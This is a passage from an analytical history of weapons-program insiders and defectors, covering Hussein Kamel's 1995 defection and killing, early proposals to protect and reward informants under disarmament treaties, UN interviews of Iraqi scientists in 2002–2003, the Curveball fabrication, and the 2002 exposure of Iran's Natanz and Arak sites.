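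At his first press conference in Amman, Kamel gave a better-sounding reason for defecting, complaining that Iraqis were suffering needlessly because Saddam would not cooperate fully with the UN. Baram thinks Kamel had good reason to present himself this way but was also a genuine pragmatist, who had argued for a freer economy in 1989. This does not show that he acted from conscience. In three hours with the inspectors he expressed no regret about the weapons, and he spoke with some pride about fuses, missile engines and the 80 rubber boats a day his factories had once made.

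### The drive to Amman

About thirty people crossed the border with Kamel in a column of luxury cars. They included his brother, who had married another of Saddam's daughters, and both couples' children. The guards let them through in under fifteen minutes. Half the group later chose to go back.

Saddam telephoned a Republican Guard commander around noon the next day. The commander recalled screaming and curses, and then the voice of Saddam's younger son Qusay, who told him to kill Kamel at once if he came near. Woods, Palkki and Stout (2011) quote this recollection in *Hussein Kamil*, part of a book based on Saddam's captured recordings. Kamel had not yet told the inspectors anything, so the regime wanted him dead for leaving.

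Uday hurried to Amman with Ali Hassan al-Majid, Kamel's uncle and the defence minister until July, to ask for the defectors' return. King Hussein gave them ten minutes and refused. Back in Baghdad, Ali Hassan announced on television that the family had unanimously agreed that anyone could shed Kamel's blood with impunity. By tribal custom, this meant that his relatives would not avenge him.

### What the inspectors had already found

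The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up after the 1991 war, was responsible for finding and eliminating Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear program. By 1995 UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, had no confidence in Iraq's account of its biological program. Iraq had insisted since 1992 that the program consisted of a little defensive research by ten people. In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council that Iraq had obtained or tried to obtain everything it needed to produce biological agents, and that it had not accounted for a large quantity of growth medium, which is used to feed bacteria.

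Iraq made a partial admission on 1 July 1995, five weeks before Kamel left. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), which passed UNSCOM's report to the Council that October, Iraqi officials admitted in a short oral presentation that Iraq had run an offensive biological weapons program and produced large quantities of two agents at a site called Al Hakam, but denied putting either agent into a weapon. They repeated this account in a written declaration on 4 August. UNSCOM had therefore obtained the main admission without an insider, by refusing to accept Iraqi accounts that its experts knew to be false.

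UNSCOM was much less suspicious about chemical weapons and missiles. Ekeus had reported in June that the commission had achieved most of what it needed in both fields, and Iraq was pressing him to close the files so that the Council would lift the oil embargo. Over the summer, Iraq threatened to stop cooperating altogether if it saw no progress on sanctions by 31 August.

### Baghdad confesses first

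Iraq reversed its position within a week of Kamel's departure. On 13 August an Iraqi minister, Amer Rashid, wrote to invite Ekeus back to Baghdad. He said the government had found that Kamel had ordered technicians to hide important information and to keep this from the country's leaders. The next day Deputy Prime Minister Tariq Aziz withdrew the deadline.

Ekeus arrived on 17 August and learned that evening that Iraq's declaration of 4 August was no longer valid. Iraq now said that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the Gulf War. Over the next two days officials also admitted that Iraq had produced and tested engines for Scud-type missiles, which it had always denied.

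On 20 August, as he was about to leave, Ekeus complained publicly that he had not received a single document. Amer soon contacted him and suggested that he stop at a farm on the way to the airfield. Amer said the farm had belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house the UNSCOM party found metal and wooden boxes full of papers, microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and some banned missile parts. Cockburn put the number of boxes at 147. Most of the papers concerned the nuclear program, but many dealt with chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles.

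Hardly anyone believed Iraq's story that Kamel had hidden the weapons documents from Saddam. Kamel called it a joke when he heard it two days later. Iraqi officials soon undermined it by admitting that in summer 1991 a "high authority" had ordered the directors of weapons sites to pack their important documents and give them to the security organisations. Kamel could have been that authority, since he oversaw the sites, but the men who collected the boxes answered to the presidential security apparatus.

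Blaming Kamel was useful, however. Baram points out that Iraqi officers bitterly resented giving the UN information about their weapons. If Kamel had betrayed the secrets anyway, they could blame him rather than Saddam for the disclosures.

Gaps in the documents Iraq gave up suggest that officials had a chance to vet them, although Baram thought at the time that they did not. The reporter Barton Gellman told FRONTLINE's *a defector's revelations* that the biological papers covered research and contained nothing on how to put an agent into a warhead. UNSCOM noticed that the records of Kamel's own headquarters and of the Defence Ministry were missing. Someone may have removed them in August 1995, or the 1991 order may never have covered them, since it applied to papers on production technology.

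The papers still exposed much that UNSCOM had missed. Iraq had declared that its work on the nerve agent VX lasted from April 1987 to September 1988, stayed in the laboratory and failed. UNSCOM now concluded that the work had run from at least May 1985 to December 1990 and had reached industrial scale. When confronted, Iraq admitted making 65 tonnes of a chemical it used only for VX, enough for roughly 90 tonnes of the agent. The papers also revealed at least $100 million of undeclared purchases for the main chemical weapons plant.

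### Three hours in Amman

Ekeus met Kamel on the evening of 22 August. He brought Maurizio Zifferero, who led the IAEA's work in Iraq, and Nikita Smidovich, an UNSCOM missile specialist. A member of King Hussein's court translated from Arabic while Smidovich took the notes that became UNSCOM/IAEA's *Note for the File* (1995). The note is one man's record of a translated conversation, although it reads like a transcript, and some passages are muddled.

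Kamel mostly confirmed existing information about the nuclear program. Iraq had admitted to developing centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, but said the work had taken place at Tuwaitha. Zifferero already suspected another site, Rashdiya, and suggested it when Kamel named a place nearby. Kamel agreed that Rashdiya had been the main centre and said the Iraqis had named Tuwaitha to divert attention. He said they had built centrifuges from both special steel and carbon fibre, and that the carbon fibre ones reached 60,000 revolutions a minute. Designers had studied bombs of 12, then 9, then 5 tonnes, since a lighter bomb was easier to deliver, but had never come close to a test.

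Kamel's answers on biological weapons added little, and leading questions made some of them less valuable. He said the main effort went into anthrax and that there had been missile warheads, though very few. When Ekeus asked, "25?", Kamel said yes. Baghdad had given that figure five days earlier, so his agreement was much weaker confirmation than if he had offered the number himself.

Kamel gave more useful information about what Iraq had kept. He said the Special Guards had two Scud launchers, one of them in pieces, at the same place as computer disks on the nuclear program, and that Qusay knew the location. He also said that workers in the military industries had taken documents home on instructions, that missile blueprints were in a safe place, and that the launchers were a first step towards resuming production. He sent for a major who had left Iraq with him, and the major confirmed that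 someone had hidden missile moulds on his farm and removed them in 1992. The inspectors could follow up these leads, though the launchers moved around and Kamel did not know exactly where they were.

Smidovich asked whether Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and agents. Kamel's answer, "Nothing remained," would prove to be his most important statement. He later added that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons, and that Iraq had also destroyed its biological weapons and missiles. He said no nuclear work was continuing, though the blueprints survived on microfiche.

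Smidovich pressed Kamel on when the weapons had been destroyed. Kamel said it was after the inspection teams arrived, and told the inspectors not to underestimate their effect on Iraq. Smidovich objected that they had found no traces of destruction. Kamel replied that Iraq had destroyed the weapons before the inspectors came, and that they had found the burial place. The two answers conflict unless he was talking about different weapons, and the notes do not make clear whether he was.

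Kamel was also wrong about other things he should have known, and he often said he could not remember. He denied that Iraq had begun a crash program in 1990 to make a bomb from the enriched uranium in its reactor fuel, although Baghdad had already admitted it to the IAEA. He said the VX program had ended with the Iran-Iraq war in 1988. He did not recall any flight tests of chemical warheads, but Iraq soon admitted to three.

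Kamel may have been protecting himself, since he had directed the people who did this work. He also wanted to rule Iraq, and a future ruler would want the country rid of both weapons and sanctions. But a minister who never followed the technical details could have given the same answers. Kamel was most reliable as a judge of other evidence. When Zifferero showed him a document that a colleague had supposedly sent him, Kamel pointed out errors in its opening phrase and date, and Zifferero said the IAEA also thought it was a fake. Kamel called Khidir Hamza, the Iraqi scientist linked with the document, a professional liar.

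By 22 August, Iraq had disclosed more than Kamel did. His former colleagues did not know what he remembered, or that he would play down some of it, so they had to assume he would tell everything. Western intelligence officers may have heard more from him in private, but the public breakthroughs came from Iraqi officials and their documents. If Kamel had died before reaching Amman, and Iraqi officials had been sure he had said nothing, Iraq would probably have kept to its declaration of 4 August.

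### What his flight changed

In their next report, the United Nations inspectors wrote that the new information had greatly sped up their work, saving them considerable time on further inspections and on tracing Iraq's purchases abroad. Richard Haass, an American foreign policy analyst, told FRONTLINE that it gave UNSCOM "a real lease on life". Critics had argued that the inspectors were searching empty places, and supporters could now reply that Iraq would never volunteer the truth. In 1996 the inspectors demolished Al Hakam.

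Scott Ritter, who led inspections into Iraqi concealment, recalled that UNSCOM also began to collect its own intelligence, with methods that normally only governments used. That made UNSCOM more effective, but Iraq could more easily accuse it of spying.

Ekeus was optimistic at first. He told reporters on 23 August that if Iraq kept its promise of full cooperation, the Security Council would have no choice but to lift the sanctions, according to Reuters' *Jordan* (1995). Baram expected a delay of at least six months while the inspectors read the documents. The embargo outlasted both UNSCOM and Saddam's government, although from late 1996 Iraq could sell oil to buy food and medicine. Every new Iraqi admission showed that an earlier declaration had been false, which made later declarations harder to believe.

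### The way back

The king of Jordan gave Kamel a guesthouse and then a palace. Kamel tried to lead the Iraqi exiles, but they rejected him. Ahmed Chalabi, who headed one of the main opposition groups, told Fedarko that they considered Kamel a war criminal and ignored him. A senior Jordanian security official described Kamel as completely inflexible and convinced that only he could save Iraq.

King Hussein also became less enthusiastic about the defectors. Many Jordanians objected to his support for them, and Jordan wanted to keep its Iraqi oil and trade. In October the government moved the families out of the palace into plainer quarters on the airport road. By January Kamel was quarrelling constantly with the others and had reportedly been in hospital with exhaustion.

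The sisters wanted to go home, and their mother in Baghdad sent assurances that it would be safe. According to the Jordanian official, they cried and pleaded, and swore on the Koran that they would kill themselves if Saddam's men killed their husbands. Like Chang, Kamel had got his wife and children out of the country, but his wife was Saddam's daughter, and her mother could still contact her.

On 19 February 1996 Saddam pardoned both brothers. The next day they drove to the border, where Uday and Qusay met them. On 23 February the Iraqi media announced that the sisters had divorced husbands who had "betrayed the homeland", and that evening the Interior Ministry reported that Kamel was dead.

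### A pardon, a clan and the security police

Accounts of the return and the killing differ, including on who died. The Interior Ministry listed Kamel and two brothers among the dead. Fedarko's report, citing the Iraqi news agency, added their father, who Baram had thought was already dead. FRONTLINE's account includes a sister and her children. The ministry and the news agency both reported an armed clash at the house where Kamel was staying.

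According to FRONTLINE, Saddam invited Kamel back with a promise of safety, but the files show Kamel asking to return. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Two Handwritten Letters Addressed to Saddam Hussein* (1996) summarises letters in which he begged forgiveness, addressed the accusation that he had spied for America, and explained what had forced him to leave. If the archive's date of 1 February is right, he was pleading more than two weeks before the 17 February request that Fedarko describes. He could have been answering an invitation relayed by his mother-in-law, but nobody had to trick him into wanting to return.

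Threats against his relatives may also explain Kamel's return. Opposition groups claimed 120 arrests after the defection, two other members of Saddam's circle disappeared, and the regime cast out the defectors' families, so Kamel had reason to worry about the people he had left behind. But in an interview with a French news agency on 19 February, he insisted that returning was his own decision and that he had no quarrel with Saddam. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Report written by General Husayn Kamil Hasan requesting permission to return* (1996) preserves the Iraqi copy of the interview, which reads like a news item despite its title. Days earlier, he had praised Iraq's progress towards a multi-party system. He would have said much the same under threat, so the interview is weak evidence either way. The evidence that he returned because he was miserable and his ambitions had failed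 is much stronger than the evidence that he was coerced.

Officials described the killing as clan vengeance. The ministry said that young men of the al-Majid family had killed Kamel and his brothers in an armed confrontation, and the news agency added that they did it because of his treason. Ali Hassan said that day that they had "cut off the treacherous branch from our noble family tree". Relatives may well have fired the shots, since some of them hated him and the family had given them permission in its August declaration.

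The state was also involved. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Hussein, Kamel al-Majid* lists a file from the General Security Directorate, Iraq's internal security police, containing a report on its force's role in the killing and the security measures taken. It is unclear from the description whether its men fired, surrounded the house or kept other people away. Even keeping people away would mean that the security police knew about the attack and let it happen.

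The timing also suggests that the regime was involved. The divorces removed Saddam's daughters from their husbands' households hours before the shooting, and Uday's television station broke both stories. Cockburn took this as a sign that Uday may have played a part. He also thought the murders turned a propaganda victory into a political disaster, which is a reason to doubt that Saddam planned them from the start. Saddam may have meant the pardon when he gave it. Yet it seems very unlikely that anyone in Iraq would have killed the president's pardoned son-in-law, with the security police present, without believing that the president approved. Because the clan did the killing, Saddam could also claim that he had kept his word.

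Kamel's killing punished him for disloyalty and for calling for Saddam's overthrow, and it warned others. It could not protect any secret, because Iraq had surrendered the documents six months earlier. The Iraqi scientists whom inspectors sought to interview in 2002 and 2003 all knew what had happened to him.

### "Nothing remained"

American leaders later used Kamel's defection to argue for war. In August 2002, seven years after the interview, Vice President Dick Cheney told an audience of veterans that Saddam had resumed his efforts to get nuclear weapons, citing testimony from defectors, including Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. Kamel had told Zifferero the opposite. He might have told American officers something different in private, but he had been dead since early 1996 and could not have known what Iraq did afterwards.

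President George W. Bush said in October 2002 that Hussein Kamel's defection had forced Iraq to admit producing more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other agents. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that the defection had also led to Iraq's admission about VX. Both statements were broadly accurate about what happened in 1995. But neither man mentioned that Kamel had also said Iraq destroyed these weapons, so listeners would naturally have assumed they still existed.

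The governments had reasonable grounds to distrust Kamel's claim that the weapons had been destroyed. He had been wrong about VX and the crash program, and he had an interest in ending sanctions. Iraq had no records to prove the destruction and had lied about destroying weapons before. In 1992 it declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles, when the true figure was 83, to hide that it was making its own engines. In October 1995, after hearing Kamel, UNSCOM wrote that it could not rule out remaining stocks of VX. The inspectors also had reason to keep his statement quiet, because Saddam did not know how much Kamel had told them.

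Those were reasons to present the statement with its weaknesses and let the public weigh it. Instead it stayed out of public view until late February 2003, when the American press reported it and the CIA flatly denied the report. The interview notes became public within days, and the invasion began about three weeks later.

American-led investigators then searched Iraq for well over a year. They reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. They found some chemical shells from before 1991 but no stockpile, so Kamel had been right about the main question in 2003, whether Iraq still had stockpiles of banned weapons.

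Opponents of the war also had reason to quote Kamel selectively, since he had said that Iraq was keeping the means to restart its weapons programs. Some evidence supports that claim too. In June 2003 Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge project, dug up centrifuge parts and drawings he had buried in his Baghdad garden twelve years earlier. Kamel had named him to the inspectors as one of two men who held a lot of information on microfiche.

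It is harder to establish who ordered the concealment. The officials the Americans held after the invasion often cooperated, but they tended to blame people who had died or fled abroad and so could not contradict them.

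## Attempts to protect and reward insiders, 1958 to 2003

No law protected Vanunu, Chang, Pasechnik or Kamel when they handed over what they knew. Disarmament planners had been thinking about this problem since the 1950s, and several Americans designed treaties that would require citizens to report their own government's secret weapons, protect them from punishment and, in some versions, pay them. Governments never adopted these plans. The closest thing to a test came in Iraq in 2002, when the UN Security Council allowed inspectors to take weapons scientists abroad with their families, but no scientist went. By then the prospect of asylum had drawn an informant who invented what he reported.

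### Inspection by the people

In *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), Seymour Melman, who taught industrial engineering at Columbia University, estimated that a country would need 200 to 400 large missiles to devastate one of the earth's larger land areas. Building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 worker-years. Cheating on that scale would depend on thousands of people keeping quiet, and a single defector could expose it. Under Melman's idea of "inspection by the people", a disarmament treaty would make it each citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate.

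Melman knew that many American factory workers had no idea what their products were for, so his proposed inspectorate would publish the signs of illegal work, such as parts machined to unusual precision or military components made in university workshops. People would send their reports by post. Inspectors would regularly mail themselves test letters from all over the country, and any that went missing would show that someone was interfering. This would catch a government that blocked the mail, but perhaps not one that opened letters, noted who had sent them and passed them on. Melman wanted the inspectorate to protect anyone who reported, if necessary by helping them move to another country, but he left the legal details to others.

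The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed rewards and protection for informants in *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a stronger United Nations. Under the clauses quoted in *Societal Verification* (Rotblat 1993), anyone with information about a violation would have to report it immediately to a UN inspection service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewarding informants and for giving them and their families asylum, and no nation could penalise them "directly, or indirectly".

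Lewis Bohn, who had raised the idea in a 1956 RAND Corporation memorandum, also favoured financial rewards but relied more on criminal law. Each member state would have to make it a crime to break the agreement or to hide a violation from the inspectors. It would also have to publicise that law to its people, and failing to do so would itself be a major violation. This requirement was shrewd, because outsiders can check whether a government has publicised a law much more easily than they can find a hidden factory.

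The physicist Leo Szilard described the largest reward in his 1961 book of stories, *The Voice of the Dolphins*. The accused government would pay the informant a million dollars, tax-free, and the informant would have to return the money if the information proved false. Szilard also imagined offices where an informant could walk in with his family, make a statement and receive asylum.

Melman had evidence that people might cooperate. In 1958 pollsters in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, India and Japan asked people whether they would report someone in their country who was secretly making forbidden weapons. The share who said yes ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan. Scientists and engineers were more likely to say yes than everyone else (84% compared with 69%), but they made up only about 1.5% of the samples. Melman accepted that fewer people would act than said they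 would, but thought that even half as many would be a powerful deterrent.

The poll question was badly worded for this purpose. In *Arms Control Procedure*, a law journal article that re-examined the idea, Portnoy (1971) pointed out that respondents may not have realised that "someone" could include their own government. This matters because reporting the defence ministry is much harder than reporting a rogue arms dealer.

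Portnoy also doubted that anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to travel, against the wishes of a hostile government. He thought a law requiring people to report would not help much either, because citizens whose government told them both to report and to keep quiet would usually do nothing. Even if a state repealed its secrecy laws, colleagues and officials could still punish an informant informally. He proposed persuading citizens that the treaty served their country, so that reporting would feel patriotic.

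Soviet leaders readily endorsed the idea in public. When a scientist asked Nikita Khrushchev in September 1960 whether he would let the whole population act as inspectors, he said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. The promise did not bind him, since there was no treaty to sign. Melman had already concluded that inspectors could not expect much help from citizens in the Soviet system.

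Interest faded later in the 1960s. Bansak (2012) attributes this to the worsening Cold War and to reconnaissance satellites, which let governments check on each other without involving their citizens.

### Rotblat's case for societal verification

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, revived the idea when the Cold War ended. He called it societal verification and wanted it for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. For other weapons, he argued, governments would generally accept a system that caught 90 to 95% of violations, but this would not be enough once everyone had agreed to give up nuclear weapons, because a state that hid even a few bombs could blackmail the rest. He did not expect instruments and inspectors alone to catch the remaining violations.

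Rotblat proposed two measures. The treaty would make reporting to an international authority both a right and a duty under each member's own law, so that disclosing a hidden weapon would no longer be treason. Organisations of scientists would also keep a register of specialists and watch for those who changed jobs, stopped publishing or hired more young engineers than a project could need. The second measure had the considerable advantage that no one inside the secret program would have to speak.

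He used Vanunu as an example of how states enforce loyalty, listing his long prison sentence alongside Andrei Sakharov's exile and the execution of the Rosenbergs. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War, later made Vanunu the model for the whole scheme. In *Statement on behalf of Mordechai Vanunu*, Ellsberg conceded that there had been few other examples in the 35 years since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect.

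Vanunu's case is an awkward precedent because Israel had signed no treaty that his disclosure could have helped enforce. Rotblat's law would have given him a defence in court if Israel had joined the treaty and its judges had respected the clause.

Even supporters worried that reporting would work only in countries where people can speak freely. Rotblat considered the case of Saddam Hussein's Iraq. He argued that if Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would take this as a sign that it wanted nuclear weapons and cut off its trade. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, which would make reporting easier, and a handful of genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. He added that even dictatorships have scientists with a conscience.

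The second branch is the weak point, because an office in Baghdad helps only if people can visit it without the security police finding out, or can count on leaving the country afterwards. Rotblat also wanted the authority to disregard anonymous reports, to keep out hoaxers. That would have forced the Iraqis in most danger to give their names. Bohn, by contrast, had suggested telephone offices so that people could report anonymously.

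The term "societal verification" has since changed meaning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* applies it to satellite imagery, social media and large data sets that outside experts can study. In *Revisiting Societal Verification for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, Al-Sayed (2022) criticises this newer version, arguing that it departs from the original and that states have co-opted it.

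### Resolution 1441 and the scientists of Baghdad

On 8 November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq what it called a final opportunity to disarm. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to let inspectors from the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the UN commission that had replaced UNSCOM, speak privately to anyone they chose, wherever they chose. The inspectors could decide to interview people outside Iraq and help them travel there with family members. The resolution gave the people interviewed no right to asylum, money or protection afterwards.

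Iraqi scientists were important witnesses because Iraq claimed to have destroyed its banned weapons without keeping proper records. UNMOVIC (2003) told the Council that it needed supporting evidence in the form of documents, physical remains or testimony from people who had taken part. Iraq supplied a list of more than 500 names at the request of Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, who now ran UNMOVIC.

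By 28 January 2003 UNMOVIC had requested 16 private interviews and held none, according to the IAEA (2003). One man came to the hotel with an Iraqi official and refused to talk without a witness. The next day the IAEA corrected its figures, saying that the 16 requests had gone to 13 people, three of whom the inspectors had asked twice.

The first private interview took place on 6 February, the day after Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case against Iraq to the Security Council. Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) reported that the interview was with a biological weapons scientist and that a senior Iraqi official announced it at a press conference, so the interview was not secret.

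More people then agreed to private interviews. On 7 March Blix told the Council that 10 of the 38 people UNMOVIC had asked for one had accepted its terms, seven of them in the past week, according to his speech as published on Al-Bab, a website about the Arab world. A few days later the IAEA counted nine private interviews since 28 February and five that did not take place because the scientists insisted on conditions such as a tape recorder. When the inspectors left on 18 March, they had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). Nuclear scientists were just as cautious. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose, but only two agreed to talk alone and without a tape.

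A change in the Iraqi government's attitude probably explains much of the rise. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* notes that Baghdad reportedly discouraged private interviews until about mid-February. Blix said in March that Iraq seemed to have started encouraging people not to ask for an official to be present or for the interview to be recorded. If so, many scientists were following instructions both when they refused private interviews and when they later agreed to them, and the inspectors could not tell how freely even those who agreed were speaking.

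Scientists had reason to demand a witness or a tape, because someone who talked to inspectors alone could not prove afterwards what they had said. If the inspectors then found something, the security police would suspect whoever they had just interviewed, and a recording was the best defence. Powell told the Council that Iraqi scientists had been made to sign papers acknowledging that revealing secrets was punishable by death. Parts of his speech proved badly wrong, so the claim needs caution, but people in Baghdad remembered the killing of Hussein Kamel.

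Washington had placed most hope in the clause allowing interviews abroad, which was meant to solve this problem. Blix had doubted from the start that he could take people out if the government did not want them to go. TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* reported that interviews would take place in Cyprus within days, but that the resolution contained no guidance on how to move the scientists and their families. Cyprus would host the meetings but would not grant asylum. A Cypriot official told the Mail & Guardian that the scientists were a high security risk and could stay only a few days. Britain and the United States had offered to take people in, which helped somewhat. But a scientist who accepted would have had to trust several governments and leave behind cousins, in-laws and friends whom the regime could still reach.

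Nadis, in *Spiriting away scientists*, reports that the Bush administration asked UNMOVIC to pursue defections aggressively, and that some American officials favoured removing weapons experts by force if they would not leave. Blix answered that his team would not abduct anybody and was "not serving as a defection agency". He was right to refuse force, since a scientist taken against his will makes a poor witness, and his relatives would suffer as if he had volunteered. His reluctance about defections is easier to criticise, because a scientist who had to return to Baghdad after talking in Cyprus would have been safer staying at home. On 7 March Blix was still planning to request interviews abroad "shortly", but none took place before the inspectors left.

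Most of the scientists whose interviews were among the 40 missing probably had no hidden stockpile to reveal. An Iraqi nuclear scientist was asked in December whether the inspectors had offered him a trip abroad. He said no and added that Iraq had nothing to hide, according to Dawn's *UN starts questioning Iraqi scientists*. He was largely right about weapons. But the regime's threats hurt Iraq too, because they made such denials worthless as evidence. A frightened man would have said the same thing whether or not it was true.

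### What Obeidi kept in his garden

At least one scientist did have something to reveal. Mahdi Obeidi, the former head of the centrifuge project, still had its parts and drawings buried in his garden. Kamel had named him to the inspectors in 1995, but Obeidi revealed nothing over the next eight years, through the rest of UNSCOM's inspections and all of UNMOVIC's.

Blix told the Security Council in early June 2003 that, with Saddam gone, "knowledgeable witnesses should no longer be inhibited", according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). Obeidi's case supported this. When he handed the material to the Americans that month, he said he had hidden it on the regime's orders and kept silent out of fear for his family. Because he now needed American protection, he had a reason to claim he had acted from fear rather than loyalty.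 But the timing supports his account, since he came forward within weeks of the regime's fall.

He had approached the Americans through the nuclear analyst David Albright, but American soldiers briefly detained him while he was talking to the CIA. He and his family moved to the United States later that year.

His papers would have saved Iraq a good deal of time if it had restarted enrichment, so the fact that they were still buried is fairly good evidence that it had not. An inspector who obtained them in 2002 would have learned that Iraq had kept the knowledge but was not using it, and both facts would have been useful that winter.

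### Curveball

The case for war relied instead on Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who was out of Saddam's reach. He had arrived in Germany in 1999 and applied for asylum. He told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had worked on trailer-mounted laboratories that made biological weapons at a seed plant at Djerf al-Nadaf, near Baghdad, and that an accident there in 1998 had killed twelve technicians. The Germans gave him asylum and sent about a hundred reports of his debriefings to the American Defense Intelligence Agency, which knew him by the code name Curveball.

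He was a plausible witness because he had really worked at the plant and his training let him describe equipment in convincing detail. UN inspectors had wondered about mobile laboratories for years, so his story also matched what many analysts expected.

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had mobile plants for making germ weapons. In his speech on 5 February, Powell described an eyewitness who had supervised one of these plants and had been there when the twelve technicians died. A presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all the American information on the plants had come from this man, and that he had made it up. After the invasion, American officials identified two captured trailers as mobile plants, but investigators later concluded that they were almost certainly built to make hydrogen for balloons. In 2011 al-Janabi told *The Guardian* that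 he had lied because he wanted to bring down Saddam. Asylum may have mattered more to him at first, since in 1999 he could hardly have foreseen the war.

Ordinary checks would have caught him, and several people had begun to make them. The simplest was to look at his employment record. He had been dismissed in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the mobile laboratories. After the invasion, investigators soon learned this from his former superiors and colleagues in Iraq. Before the invasion, it was difficult to interview people inside Iraq, but not Iraqis who had left.

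Satellite photographs of the plant showed a wall where he said trailers drove in and out. Analysts explained the wall away as a possible deception, so the photographs could not disprove his story. UN inspectors visited the plant a few days after Powell's speech and found seed-processing equipment. They found no mobile facilities for producing weapons anywhere in Iraq.

The Americans had not properly questioned Curveball, Germany's Iraqi informant, before the Iraq war. The Germans would not let them interview him and said that he disliked Americans and spoke no English. Only one American met him before the war, a doctor who took a blood sample in 2000. The doctor found that he did speak English and suspected that he had a hangover. British intelligence reported that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although it did not dismiss everything he said. In 2004 a CIA officer finally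 questioned him at length, using photographs of the site he had described. He could not support his account, and the agency withdrew his reports.

The supposed corroboration was also weak, because another source adds something only if he is independent and has passed a check himself. Powell mentioned three other human sources. One was an Iraqi major whom an exile group had brought forward. The Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled him a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody attached the warning to his earlier report.

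The Sunday Times had put Vanunu through tests of this kind before it published. Al-Janabi's technical knowledge was real, so his account was bound to impress experts who judged only whether it was possible. They also needed to establish whether he had been present for what he described.

### Hamza, and who decides what to believe

Khidir Hamza, whom Kamel had called a liar, really had been an insider, a physicist who worked on Iraq's bomb. He left the country in 1994, settled in the United States and published a memoir, *Saddam's Bombmaker*. In the summer of 2002 he told a Senate committee that Iraq had more than ten tonnes of uranium and one tonne of slightly enriched uranium, enough for three nuclear weapons by 2005. He had been out of Iraq for eight years and cited German intelligence for the claim. The IAEA was already keeping uranium of this kind under seal at Tuwaitha, and Iraq could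 not use any of it in a bomb without a working enrichment plant.

Albright, who had employed Hamza in the late 1990s, later said that Hamza had good information about the program up to his departure but not beyond it. The useful check for each statement was whether Hamza had seen the thing himself, and when. Much of what he said about the 1980s would have passed that check, unlike his forecast for 2005.

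In 2002 Hamza testified in Washington while Obeidi, who knew more about enrichment, kept silent in Baghdad. Retaliation tends to produce this pattern because the people with current knowledge are still within the regime's reach. Those who can speak freely have usually been away for years, and some depend on their hosts for a visa or an income.

The early planners foresaw false reports, but only Portnoy designed a full procedure for handling them. He modeled it on the European Commission on Human Rights, which had rejected about 95% of some 4,600 applications without asking the accused government to comment. Under his scheme, the accused country's rival would compare each report with its own intelligence and drop the groundless ones. The accused government would then answer the rest, and inspectors might visit.

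This filter works only if the rival wants the agreement to last. Portnoy assumed that it does, but warned that real politics does not always follow such logic. In early 2003 the United States wanted to remove Saddam from power. When the doctor who had met Curveball read a draft of Powell's speech and objected, a CIA official replied by email that the war was going to happen whatever Curveball had said.

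Szilard's refundable million-dollar payment would have given al-Janabi a reason to hesitate, and Rotblat's penalties for deliberate lies might have done the same. Germany instead gave him asylum before anyone had verified his story, and later paid him a salary. Protection probably has to come early, because a genuine insider could otherwise spend years in danger while officials check the claim, but payment can be held back until inspectors have visited the site.

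## Insiders in Iran, Russia and China since 2002

An exile group exposed two secret nuclear sites in Iran three months before the Security Council offered Iraqi scientists interviews abroad. The group never named its sources, and outsiders still disagree about whether it had any inside the program. Since then Iran has hanged nuclear workers it accused of spying, and Russia has convicted scientists of treason over research they say officials had cleared. In China a general lost his command amid reports that he had leaked nuclear data. Almost all the evidence in these cases is secret, so outsiders can seldom tell who disclosed anything.

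### Natanz and the exile group

At a press conference held by the National Council of Resistance of Iran in Washington on 14 August 2002, its spokesman, Alireza Jafarzadeh, described two secret sites being built behind front companies at Natanz and Arak. The council is the political arm of the Mojahedin-e Khalq (MEK), an Iranian opposition movement that the United States then listed as a terrorist organisation. In *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (2002), he credited the information to the council's researchers and the MEK's command inside Iran. Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002) reported that the council's officials cited sources inside the Iranian government.

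The group was right about the locations. Iran later acknowledged both sites and declared them to the IAEA, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows members to enrich uranium and run reactors, but Iran had not disclosed the work. The IAEA investigated and eventually found Iran in breach of its obligations. A National Defense University case study, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012), covers that finding.

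The group mistakenly described Natanz as a plant for making nuclear fuel, but Iran was building it to enrich uranium. Later summaries still often credit the group with exposing an enrichment plant.

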